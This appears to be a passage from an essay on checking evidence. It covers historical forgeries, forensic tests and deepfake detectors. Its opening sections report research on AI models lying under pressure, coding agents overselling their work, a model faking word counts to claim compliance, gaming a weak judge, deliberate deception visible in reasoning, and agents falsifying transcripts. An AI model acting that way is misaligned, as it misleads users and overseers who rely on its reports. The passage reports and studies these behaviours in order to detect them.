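Later work suggests that greater ability does not solve the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many leading models would lie under pressure. Serious cases may be uncommon in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, in which coding agents made their work look better than it was, in 1.8% of sessions in one collection and 0.1% in another. Neither study isolates the effect of training.

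OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately trained models against a weak automated judge. The judge gave the models' answers increasingly high marks, while a stronger evaluator found that the answers were getting worse.

### Training a model to report on itself

That experiment was part of OpenAI's work on a possible remedy. After a model answers, it receives an instruction to write a confession, which is a report on what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and where the model was unsure. During training, a separate judge scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the original answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce that reward.

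In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a number after each sentence to show that it had complied. The first sentence was marked 12 but has 11 words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement. The false counts served as evidence for its false claim of compliance. A reader could easily check them, though few would bother.

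OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations left unconfessed is higher. If the model broke its instructions in half of its responses, for example, it failed to confess about 9% of those violations.

The confessions also became more accurate while the answers got worse, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its violations. This is encouraging because the same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. Willison (2026) quotes Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, who compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating.

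OpenAI thinks the method works because a model usually finds it easier to tell the truth than to invent a coherent account that the judge will accept. This is Spence's difference in costs applied to a model's training. The difference may shrink as models get better at inventing accounts, and OpenAI's experiments were too small to settle the question. Models would also have less incentive to confess truthfully if developers used confessions to penalise the original conduct.

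A more basic limit is that a model can't confess an error it has not detected. In OpenAI's tests, almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognized its mistake. Training models to confess would therefore do little about citations that they invent by accident.

### Error, stubbornness or deception

An overseer can reject an invented citation without knowing why the model invented it, but the reason affects what she should do next. A model that didn't know the answer may need better information or permission to say "I don't know", while one that was deceiving her needs tighter supervision and perhaps different training.

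An AI's mistakes and its lies can look the same from the outside. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, hallucinations "or possibly lies". The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The invented addresses were probably mistakes, since they kept the emails from being delivered. The false statements in the text are harder to classify, because they might have helped the agents get a reply.

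To diagnose an error, the overseer needs evidence that the model did not have the right answer. She can ask it the same question repeatedly in new conversations, in neutral words and with nothing at stake. If it is still wrong, or gives a different answer each time, a mistake is the most likely explanation. *The MASK Benchmark* uses a similar comparison. It uses neutral prompts to elicit a model's view, then tests whether the model contradicts that view under pressure. A contradiction suggests that the model has the answer and is not giving it.

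Sometimes a model gives the right answer in a new conversation but defends a wrong one in a conversation where it has already committed to it. To test whether the earlier statement is responsible, an overseer can remove it or attribute it to somebody else, and see whether the defence disappears. Aditya and Gerson, who investigated the motives behind suspicious behaviour by models, found a case of this type. DeepSeek's R1 model was deceptive in one of their test environments, and they traced this to a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written for it. Other models in the study did not behave this way.

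Intentional deception takes the most evidence to establish, because the overseer has to show both that the model had the correct answer and why it gave a false one. The model's private reasoning sometimes provides this evidence. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, to work through a program exactly as written, which was beyond its abilities. They report that on such requests the reasoning often reveals deliberate deception, which would be hard to tell from a mistake in a model that produces no reasoning. In Lynch and colleagues' simulation, Gemini considered in its reasoning whether to mention the change and decided against it. But AISI's study showed that a model may still have misbehaved even if its reasoning mentions no misconduct.

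Aditya and Gerson use a model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then test them by changing one feature of the situation at a time. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs the model warned somebody, for instance by adding the concerns to the email. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling material, the rate dropped to 35%. No other single change had nearly as large an effect. But the model gave many reasons for its actions, and ethics was not the most frequent. Its stated reasons were therefore a poor guide to what caused its behavior. One weakness of the method is that changing the prompt may alter more than the researcher intended.

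The same test could apply to a false report. If a model reports a failed task as a success only when its overseer cannot see the result, that is evidence of deception. A mistake or a habit from training is more likely if the model does so whether or not the overseer can see the result. The comparison depends on accurate records of what the model did, but METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) found that AI agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

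Looking inside a model might avoid reliance on its words, but Wen and colleagues had mixed results with a detector that reads a model's internal activity while it processes text. The detector was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model. That model may have learned to be persuasive without any internal sign that its answers were false. If so, it misled people without deceiving them in the sense used here, and a lie detector would have had no lie to detect.

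## Forgers who also forged the corroboration

The invented rulings in *Mata v. Avianca* did not match a court clerk's records, which ChatGPT could not alter. Some human forgers, however, supplied or tampered with the things experts used to check their work, such as handwriting samples, a shop receipt and the shelves of a national library. Most of these frauds are older than generative AI, but they show how a check can fail when the deceiver has already planted or altered the evidence it relies on.

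### Handwriting samples by the same hand

In April 1983 the West German magazine Stern announced that it had found Hitler's diaries. It had paid 9.3 million Deutsche Marks for about sixty volumes. Konrad Kujau, a Stuttgart dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had written all of them in cheap notebooks and sprinkled tea over the pages to make them look old. He sold them through a Stern reporter, Gerd Heidemann, and said they came from a plane that crashed in 1945 while carrying Hitler's papers out of Berlin. The crash was real, and Heidemann had found the graves of the crew.

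Kujau had been forging corroboration for years. He once raised the value of an ordinary First World War helmet by adding a note that Hitler had worn it at Ypres. He also passed off a poem as Hitler's with a letter on Nazi party stationery vouching for it, though a historian later noticed that another poet had written it. The first collector to see a diary was one of Kujau's regular customers. As DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* (2023) recounts, the collector compared it with his other Hitler manuscripts and concluded that it was genuine.

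Stern's staff repeated this mistake in April 1982, more than a year after the first payments, when Heidemann and a colleague asked outside specialists to compare the handwriting. To protect the scoop, they handed over a single page instead of a volume, along with supposed samples of Hitler's writing, at least some of which were also by Kujau. One specialist, the American examiner Ordway Hilton, could not read German. He reported that "there was just no question" that one person had written both documents he received.

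Hilton may well have been right about that. Comparing handwriting can show that two documents share a writer, but the examiner relies on whoever supplied the sample for the writer's name. If Kujau forged the sample, a diary page he wrote would nearly always match it, and a page Hitler wrote would match it less often. A match with a forged sample therefore has a likelihood ratio below 1 for authenticity, which makes it evidence that the diary is forged. The specialists took the matches as strong evidence that the diaries were real because they trusted the samples.

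The historians' opinions were not independent either. Hugh Trevor-Roper, a British specialist on Nazi Germany, was cautious until he heard the false claims that chemical tests had dated the paper to before the war and that Stern knew which officer had rescued the diaries. The American magazine Newsweek sent Gerhard Weinberg to examine the volumes, and Trevor-Roper's endorsement partly persuaded him.

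Both men also found it hard to believe that anyone would forge so much. Trevor-Roper asked who "would forge sixty volumes when six would have served his purpose". Newton reasoned the same way about the 18-page document in the food delivery hoax. Both overestimated the effort required. Kujau copied much of his text from books, mainly a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, and later said he had finished one volume in three hours.

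Wilhelm Mohnke, a former SS general, had warned Heidemann that the diary placed Mohnke's old regiment in barracks it did not occupy on that date, under a name it received only later. Heidemann suggested that Hitler had been writing down his plans. Kujau had also stuck the wrong initials on a cover, FH instead of AH, and the people at Stern agreed that they must stand for "Führer Hitler".

### What paper, glue and ink can show

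Laboratory tests settled the question of authenticity within days of the announcement. *The Pursuit of Fakery* (Shell, 1983) describes how chemists at the West German federal criminal police tested parts of three volumes that bore the dates 1934, 1941 and 1943.

The chemists first looked at the diary pages under ultraviolet light, and the pages glowed. In the mid-1950s, papermakers began using optical brighteners, which make paper look whiter by absorbing ultraviolet light and giving off visible light. The chemists confirmed that brighteners caused the glow by separating them from the paper.

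They tested the bindings with infrared spectroscopy. Different chemical bonds absorb different wavelengths of infrared light, so the pattern of absorption helps to identify a substance. The glue and the bindings both contained ingredients that manufacturers did not use until after the war, and one binding included a polyester that nobody made before 1953.

The remaining test dated the writing itself. Charged particles in ink, such as chloride ions, slowly move once the ink is on the page, so an examiner can estimate the ink's age from their movement. The test can date documents up to about ten years old. The ink in two of the three volumes was no more than two years old. Antonio Cantu, an ink specialist at the FBI, told Shell that this test would have exposed the diaries even if Kujau had used old paper and old ink.

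Heidemann could choose which handwriting samples the specialists saw, but neither he nor Kujau could change the date when papermakers began using brighteners. Ink examiners have a similar outside reference. By 1983 the US Treasury held over 4,000 inks, which manufacturers had sent in voluntarily. An examiner separates the ink on a suspect document into its dyes and compares them with the collection to identify its formula. If the manufacturer introduced that formula after the date on the document, somebody backdated it.

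These tests are much better at exposing a forgery than at confirming a genuine document. Suppose that half of all forgers use modern paper with brighteners and half find old paper. A glowing page in a diary dated 1934 is close to proof of forgery. A page that does not glow favors authenticity by a likelihood ratio of only 2, because every genuine page from 1934 would pass and so would half of the forged ones. If all forgers learn to use old paper, passing the test is no evidence that a page is genuine. Old paper was easy to find even in 1983, and Gary Herbertson of the FBI told Shell that a criminal could get it easily.

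### A real receipt for a different sheet

Mark Hofmann, a Salt Lake City dealer in rare documents, was a far more careful forger than Kujau. His most ambitious forgery was a copy of the "Oath of a Freeman", a pledge of loyalty printed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in about 1639. Historians believe it was the first item printed in Britain's North American colonies. Later printings preserve the words, but no original was known to survive, so no expert could compare Hofmann's version with a genuine one.

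A buyer of Hofmann's forged "Oath of a Freeman" would ask where he had found it, so in 1985 he printed a second, quite different sheet with the same title. He slipped it into the stock of the Argosy Book Store in New York and bought it for $25. The shop gave him a receipt for an "Oath of a Freeman", which he could use to account for the first forgery.

The receipt was genuine and the shop's staff were honest, so they would have truthfully confirmed the sale to any buyer who telephoned. But the receipt was for a different item from the sheet that Hofmann later offered, through New York dealers, to the Library of Congress for $1.5 million. A receipt that recorded the first few lines of text would have exposed the switch. The Library did not buy the sheet, although its specialists found nothing in it to rule out a seventeenth-century date. That finding was weak evidence for the date, because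 Hofmann had chosen the paper and made the ink to pass such an examination.

By that autumn Hofmann was heavily in debt and close to exposure over another deal. In October 1985 he killed two people with home-made bombs, and the police began to investigate the documents he had sold, several of which had already satisfied experts. Two forensic examiners, George Throckmorton and William Flynn, studied them under a microscope and found that the surface of the ink on many of the handwritten ones had cracked in a pattern like reptile skin. Other documents of the same age did not have these cracks.

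The examiners found by experiment why the ink had cracked. Hofmann wrote in iron gall ink, the usual ink of the period, which starts pale and darkens over time. When the examiners mixed such ink with gum arabic, a traditional thickener, and aged it quickly with chemicals, it cracked in the same way. Hofmann had reproduced the ingredients and colour of old ink, but not the effect of a century or more of slow drying.

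The cracks could not show whether the "Oath" was forged, because it was printed. Police instead used an ordinary business record to trace Hofmann's printing plates to an engraving company in Salt Lake City. He pleaded guilty to murder and fraud in January 1987 and later explained to prosecutors how he had forged the "Oath" and its history.

### Planted in the archive

The seller supplies the receipt, so a cautious buyer might prefer a record in a public collection. John Drewe, an English confidence man, deceived such buyers by putting false records into those collections.

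In 1986 Drewe answered a magazine advertisement by John Myatt, an art teacher who painted "genuine fakes" for £150. Drewe commissioned paintings in the style of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists and sold them as originals. Police believed he made at least £1 million (Bailey, 1999, *The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century*). The art market expects a painting to come with a provenance, so Drewe's main contribution was to supply false ones. A provenance is the documented history of an item: who made it, when, with what, and who has changed or held it since.

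*Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (Houghton, 2003) explains Drewe's methods. Houghton was head of the library and archive at the Tate, the London art museum that was one of his main targets. To forge a bill of sale, Drewe would ask an archive for a photocopy of a real dealer's headed paper. He typed the details of an invented sale on an old typewriter, pasted them under the letterhead, sometimes added the archive's own stamp, and then photocopied the result.

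The photocopy had no old paper or ink for a laboratory to test. Paul Osborn, a document examiner, had warned in Shell's article that copying machines were the most dangerous pitfall in his profession, because a forger could copy a pasted-up document and then "lose" the original. But Drewe's copies seemed to have originals in a respected archive, and a buyer could ask to see them.

When dealers did ask, the Tate's archivist, Jennifer Booth, could not find the documents. She first suspected misfiling or theft. One missing document is weak evidence of forgery if archives regularly lose things, but each further one makes an accident less likely. If an archive misplaces 1 document in 50, independently, the chance that three particular documents are all missing is 1 in 125,000. Booth came to suspect that the originals had never existed. But she had no concrete evidence connecting the forgeries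 with Drewe, and she was frustrated that nobody acted on her reports.

Searches of this kind can't expose a forger who puts the document where the archivist will look. Librarians watch for theft, but few had considered that a reader might plant documents. Drewe had become a registered reader at the Tate and at the National Art Library, part of the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A) in London. He also gave the Tate £20,000 towards cataloguing its archive, which earned him goodwill and, Houghton suspects, earlier access to the records he wanted. A photograph of a forged Giacometti ended up in an album of works that the Hanover Gallery had handled in the 1950s. Forged exhibition catalogues replaced at least two genuine ones at the Tate and at least one at the National Art Library.

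Myatt's paintings were poor, and he had made them with modern household paint. A Nicholson expert doubted one of them but decided he must be mistaken after he saw the paperwork. Others accepted Drewe's pictures, including a former director of the Tate, the widow of the painter Nicolas de Staël and the foundation that looks after Jean Dubuffet's work. They gave more weight to the documents than to the paintings because the documents appeared to come from institutions with no stake in the sale.

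Police finally got solid evidence because Drewe had swapped a catalogue in the National Art Library for a forgery without knowing that the library owned a second copy. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) compares the forgery with the genuine catalogue. The forgery lists three works by Giacometti and illustrates one of Myatt's fakes, while the genuine catalogue lists only one Giacometti and has no pictures. When police raided Drewe's home, they also found a clean copy of the forgery, without the rusty staples and stained pages he had given the library's version.

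The V&A's record *Forged exhibition catalogue produced by John Drewe* shows how small the changes could be. The genuine catalogue is for an O'Hana Gallery exhibition of works "by members of the entertainment world", which the forged one changes to works "with contributions from" such people. The new wording would have allowed for professional artists, whose work would have looked out of place in a show by entertainers. The forgery also gives the opening date as April 14 instead of April 15.

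The second catalogue was no better guarded than the first, and Drewe could presumably have swapped it too if he had known about it. It is a good example of an independent record, meaning one made and kept by someone the claimant cannot influence, and obtained without going through the claimant. The first catalogue was also independent until Drewe got to it. A court sentenced him to six years in prison in 1999, after a trial in which Myatt testified for the prosecution.

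### A company that nobody could ask

Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) faced a problem similar to that of Drewe's buyers, but the evidence was digital and its supposed source was unnamed. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment at "a large U.S. firm" that had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in three waves and in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the best scientists gained the most. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a graduate student at MIT, was the paper's only author.

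The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, called Toner-Rodgers's work "fantastic", and his colleague David Autor said he was "floored". In May 2025 MIT disowned it, writing in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT kept its review confidential, so the public record does not show everything it asked of Toner-Rodgers or what he handed over.

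Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that he told people he had learned of the experiment from an old classmate at the company. He would have needed the company's permission to use its data, normally through a data-use agreement. In May 2025 he told other students in a WhatsApp message that he had faked this agreement. He said the data were real and that he forged the document only after the company wanted to pull out of the experiment. But Corning and 3M, the two American materials companies that a sceptical reader had thought large enough to have run it, denied running the experiment or sharing data with him.

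The paper also thanked several unnamed scientists at the lab and gave an approval number from MIT's ethics committee for a survey of the staff. A reader could have checked that number with MIT. But such committees approve plans for research on people, so the approval is no evidence that any staff answered the survey.

On January 31, 2025, Corning complained about the domain corningresearch.com to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that handles domain name disputes. WIPO found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the domain. He did not respond, and Corning won control of it.

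Whoever controls such a domain can create email addresses that look like a company's own. If a professor wrote to one of them to confirm the data, the reply would come from the person he was trying to check. Auditors know this trick from forged bank confirmations. Nobody has shown that Toner-Rodgers used the domain in this way. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist's blog post, suggests that he might have sent himself fake emails or hosted documents to show his adviser, but this is a guess. The WIPO decision adds only evidence that he had obtained a means of faking Corning's confirmation.

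To explain why experienced economists believed him, Dugan and Lahart point to a department that took honesty for granted and a strong demand for data about AI. Withholding the company's name did not look suspicious either, because this is normal in research with commercial data. The paper also reported that AI widened gaps between workers, which Autor had hoped it would narrow, and that it produced large productivity gains, which Acemoglu had doubted it would. Readers may trust a result more when it goes against what people hoped or expected, but someone who invents data can choose results with that in mind.

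Some people had doubts and kept them private. In the Good Science Project's *Academic Culture and Fraud* (2025), a critic who had questioned the paper months earlier recalls being told that even asking about the data was a breach of etiquette. One of the critic's doubts was how a first-year student found time to classify 3,000 sets of technical lab notes by hand. The essay proposes asking every author who uses private data how they got it, as a bank asks every borrower where the deposit came from. Honest authors have less reason to resent a question that everyone is asked.

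The first publicly known challenge to reach the professors came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. He wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on January 5, 2025. He thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date of May 2022, given in the paper, and he could not see why a company would keep quiet about such a valuable invention. The professors began to investigate and took the matter to MIT's committee on discipline in February.

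Specialists found further problems after MIT's statement. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* objects to the use of one novelty scale for metals, polymers and other materials, because new alloys and new polymers differ from their predecessors in very different ways. It also notes that the scores were distributed much like those in a published study of drugs, where such a pattern would make more sense. Dugan and Lahart compared two early drafts and found that the reported number of research teams at the company had fallen from 421 to 221. The number of teams in an experiment should be a matter of record, unlike an estimate, which an author may revise.

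The blog post appeared on the day of MIT's announcement, and its writer had not read the paper closely before then. Genuine papers also contain odd methods and surprisingly clean results, so these signs look stronger to someone who already knows the answer. The companies' denials are better evidence because they came from people who would know, through a channel that Toner-Rodgers did not control, though they don't rule out some other company.

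### What exposed them, and what a file lacks

Paper, glue and ink provided the evidence that exposed Kujau's forgeries and Hofmann's handwritten documents. Kujau had no tool that could reproduce forty years of chloride ions moving through paper. Such physical evidence has no direct equivalent in a purely digital item. A text file written this morning can carry a date in 1983, and its characters don't show its age. A copy is identical to the original. Digital forensics can examine the traces that software or a camera leaves in a file, but a forger can often change those traces with more software.

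Checking for factual errors carries over better to AI forgeries, though AI has made it less effective. A model that has absorbed much of the published record is less likely than Kujau to misdate a regiment's name, and a forger can ask a second model to look for mistakes before releasing the document. Facts that nobody has published are harder to match. Mohnke knew about the barracks because he had served in the regiment. Accurate copying can also expose a forger. Kujau reproduced errors from his main source, a book compiled after Hitler's death, and Hitler would have had no reason to make the same errors in a real diary.

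Checking records that the forger did not know about is the method that applies best to digital evidence. The library's second catalogue and the engraver's records have digital counterparts in backups, other people's inboxes and the logs of companies that carried a message. Digital copying takes little effort and is often automatic, so a person who invents an event today may have to account for many more records than Drewe did. The domain registration in the MIT case is one such record. The verifier still has to find these records and reach them without using a name, link or address that the claimant supplied.

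All of this evidence comes from forgeries that somebody detected. Drewe's case gives a rare hint of how many are missing from it. He is believed to have sold about 200 paintings. Bailey counted sixty traced by 1999, and the V&A put the number recovered at only around seventy in 2016. Luck also played a large part in detection. The library happened to own a duplicate, and the examination that exposed Hofmann's ink followed two murders.

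The undetected cases are probably not like the known ones. Suppose there are 100 careless forgers and 100 careful ones, and investigators catch half of the careless but only 5% of the careful. Of the 55 they catch, 50 are careless. Anyone who studied those 55 would conclude that about nine in ten forgers make crude mistakes, when only half do. The same bias makes the tests look better than they are. Ultraviolet light, for example, looks like an excellent method if it is judged only on forgeries it exposed. If AI now lets careless forgers do careful work, these old cases will overstate even further how often forgers give themselves away.

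## Detecting a fake by examining the item itself

A bank statement on a screen has no glue or ink to test, so someone who doubts it usually starts by looking at it closely. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University tested how well this works by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. The participants did modestly worse than chance, by a margin too large to be luck, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

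Participants did no better than chance on images and audio, too readily accepting synthetic items as genuine. On video and text they did worse than chance because they too readily dismissed genuine items as fabricated. Legal training gave no advantage. Participants felt most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Their confidence fell after the task, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. A judge therefore has little reason to trust a feeling of certainty that a recording is real.

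A verdict that is usually wrong is useful in principle, because the verifier can reverse it, but people would have to be wrong much more often than they are for this to help. If they called 48% of genuine videos genuine and 52% of fake ones genuine, the verdict "genuine" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.92, which should barely change the verifier's estimate of whether a video is genuine.

### What people notice in photographs and loan papers

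Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, got somewhat better results from 136 people without forensic training. They used photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Each participant saw ten genuine pictures and ten AI-generated ones, and could answer "unsure". Excluding "unsure" answers, participants were right 64.8% of the time.

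Participants recognised 93.0% of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They also called 35.8% of the genuine photographs fake, so they were only about 1.35 times as likely to call a Gemini image fake as they were to call a genuine photograph fake.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the Florida State experiment. Participants were right 82% of the time when they felt completely certain, and far less often when they felt unsure. The fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, were 72.0% correct, and the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes, were 60.6% correct. People probably spent longer on the hard pictures, so this doesn't mean that hasty judgements are better.

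Participants called 51.3% of the real receipts fake, the worst rate for any category. *The Deepfake Effect* (Kumar, Burtscher and Eckhardt, 2025) also reports, from a survey of 400 US voters, that people frequently mistake genuine political recordings for deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings of real people. Lawyers can exploit this suspicion. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), the forensics researcher Hany Farid predicts that a false claim of tampering with police body camera footage could succeed in places where people distrust the police.

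Some fakes have visible flaws. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, California judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the face of a witness in a video hardly moved, that the footage had strange cuts, and that the witness seemed to repeat the same mannerisms. Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, describe the case as one of the first in which a court detected a deepfake that a party had submitted as real evidence. They attribute her success to the obsolete technology behind the video, and expect later fakes to be less obvious.

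Professional experience might help more with documents. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, hired three people who had reviewed loan applications for a living. AI agents had taken 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms and replaced the owner's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants. The layout, fonts and amounts of money stayed the same. The editing left some mismatched numbers, which the researchers knowingly kept. They did not tell the reviewers that anyone had altered the files.

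Reviewers mentioned a real sign of forgery in 14 of the 132 judgements returned (10.6%). All 14 concerned mismatched numbers, such as an account number that differed between the summary and the details of one statement. Reviewers also complained about cropped transactions and uneven backgrounds on seven savings statements, but the genuine statements had the same flaws.

The reviewers found 9 of the 23 mismatches within a single file, but they noticed mismatches that appeared only between files in just 5 of 78 cases. They cited no real sign of forgery in the 31 files without a mismatch. The study had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, so it can't establish how often professionals catch forgeries. It suggests that professionals should spend their time comparing numbers rather than studying fonts, and software can do much of the comparing.

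### Traces that cameras and software leave

When photographs were new to the courts, judges often asked for the negatives, according to Axios. A digital photograph has no negative, but cameras and software leave measurable traces in the file.

One trace comes from the millions of light-sensitive cells in the camera's sensor. Small manufacturing differences make some cells respond slightly more strongly than others to the same light, so each camera adds its own faint, fixed pattern to its pictures. To measure the pattern, an examiner might take 50 pictures with the camera, subtract a smoothed copy of each so that mostly noise remains, and average the results. Averaging reduces random noise by the square root of the number of pictures, here a factor of about seven, while the fixed pattern keeps its strength. The examiner then extracts the noise from the disputed picture and calculates its correlation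 with the camera's pattern.

If the claimant supplies reference pictures rather than the camera itself, a match shows only that the same camera took all the pictures. Similarly, the handwriting match in the Hitler diaries case showed only that the same person had written the diaries and the samples.

Compression leaves another trace. When software saves a picture as a JPEG, the most common format for photographs, it divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 standard patterns. To save space, it rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If somebody edits the file and saves it again, the software rounds a second time, often with a different step.

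Suppose a picture was saved first with a step of 5 and then with a step of 3. The values 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 are now almost absent, although they would be common in a picture saved once with a step of 3. If an examiner finds such gaps in most of a picture but not in one corner, that corner may have come from somewhere else.

Files also carry metadata, which is information about the file itself. A camera records the time, its model and its settings, and a PDF can record which program created it and when. The most useful finding is a contradiction, such as a document dated 2021 whose metadata names a program released in 2023. Metadata that agrees with the document's stated date is much weaker evidence that the document is real, because anyone can edit metadata unless a cryptographic signature protects it.

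An examiner can check the geometry of a scene with little more than a ruler. If the scene has a single light source, the examiner can draw a line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it. Several such lines should meet at one point, which may lie well outside the picture, or run parallel. If the lines from one person's shadow miss the point where the others meet, someone may have added that person later. Examiners can test reflections and the edges of buildings in a similar way.

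A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from many labelled examples to score fakes higher than genuine items. It does not measure any one trace that an examiner has chosen. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and it flags any item that scores above that threshold.

| Method | What it needs | What a finding means | What it means to find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | The camera, or pictures known to come from it | A match shows that this camera took the picture, although the scene may be staged | A different camera, a generator, or processing that weakened the pattern |
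| Compression traces | A file close to the original | Somebody saved the file again, often for innocent reasons; a difference between regions is more suspicious | Very little, since later saves can erase the traces and a fully generated picture may have none |
| Metadata | The original file, not a screenshot | A contradiction suggests alteration or a wrongly set clock | Very little, since metadata is easy to edit |
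| Light and geometry | Clear shadows, reflections or straight edges | The scene is impossible as shown, unless it had several lights or the examiner misplaced a point | The scene may be real, staged, or altered in a way that doesn't affect the light |
| Trained classifier | Training examples similar to the item | The item resembles known fakes | The item is genuine, or a kind of fake the classifier has not learned |

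Several of these methods are useless for the documents people most often need to check. A statement that a bank's software produced as a PDF was not made with a camera and has no shadows, so an examiner can check only its metadata, internal structure and contents. Ren and colleagues cite a system for medical certificates that combines a PDF's internal objects and metadata with checks for overlaid text.

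### How detectors perform on unfamiliar material

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested whether classifiers work as well on documents as on other pictures. They collected 545 photographs of documents, such as receipts, tickets and books, and 545 ordinary photographs, and made AI versions of both sets with the same generators. They ran six classifiers, setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine pictures.

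The last two columns below, calculated from the detection rates, show how strongly each detector's verdict on a document should move a verifier.

| Detector | Fake ordinary photographs caught | Fake documents caught | A flag multiplies the odds that a document is fake by | A pass multiplies the odds that it is genuine by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 72.7% | 59.4% | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| B-Free | 65.3% | 51.5% | 10.3 | 2.0 |
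| MIRROR | 56.2% | 49.4% | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| OmniAID | 38.0% | 29.5% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| DRCT | 14.4% | 19.0% | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Effort | 2.9% | 5.3% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Even when the best detector passes a document as genuine, the odds that it is genuine only about double. Another detector, Effort, flagged fake documents hardly more often than genuine ones. Fu and colleagues found that the traces of generation in documents are concentrated in small areas, mainly those with a lot of text, whereas many detectors examine only the centre of a picture. Training detectors on documents reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

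Those fakes came from a laboratory, whereas Deepfake-Eval-2024 collects deepfakes that people shared on social media during 2024. Researchers often rate detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that openly available detectors lost roughly half their AUC on this collection, which would leave even a nearly perfect detector guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) adds that the commercial products did markedly worse than their vendors had advertised.

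Poor tuning may explain some of the gap. In the first tests on Deepfake-Eval-2024, three openly available detectors were right 61% to 69% of the time even after further training, compared with 82% for the leading commercial product. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% by adjusting the settings of a simple method that had done badly in those tests. If such a detector made both kinds of error equally often, its verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.

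Detectors have also done poorly on political deepfakes and faces. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) judged detectors from universities and government insufficiently effective on political deepfakes from social media. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 deepfake images to imitate the conditions of real identity checks. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%. Ordinary JPEG compression could make the detectors significantly worse, and many pictures reach a verifier through apps that compress them.

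The creator of a service called OnlyFake pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000 digital fake IDs, according to an announcement by US prosecutors cited in the survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026). Detectors for such fakes are hard to test because researchers can't freely publish real people's ID cards. For *FantasyID* (2025), Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues therefore designed imaginary cards with real people's faces, printed them, and photographed them with three devices to serve as the genuine items. They then used generative tools to make manipulated versions, which four leading detectors had difficulty detecting.

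A verifier can also show the picture to a general-purpose AI model. Tan and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, two Gemini 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. None called any of the 200 genuine photographs fake, but on average they recognised only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro recognised 7%. If one of these models calls a picture fake, it is probably right, although 200 photographs can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 1%. If it calls the picture real, the verifier learns almost nothing. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help, because the models were less accurate when they reported more confidence.

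The models in that test are about a year old. Newer ones may recognise more fakes, but they also face newer generators.

### When most items are genuine

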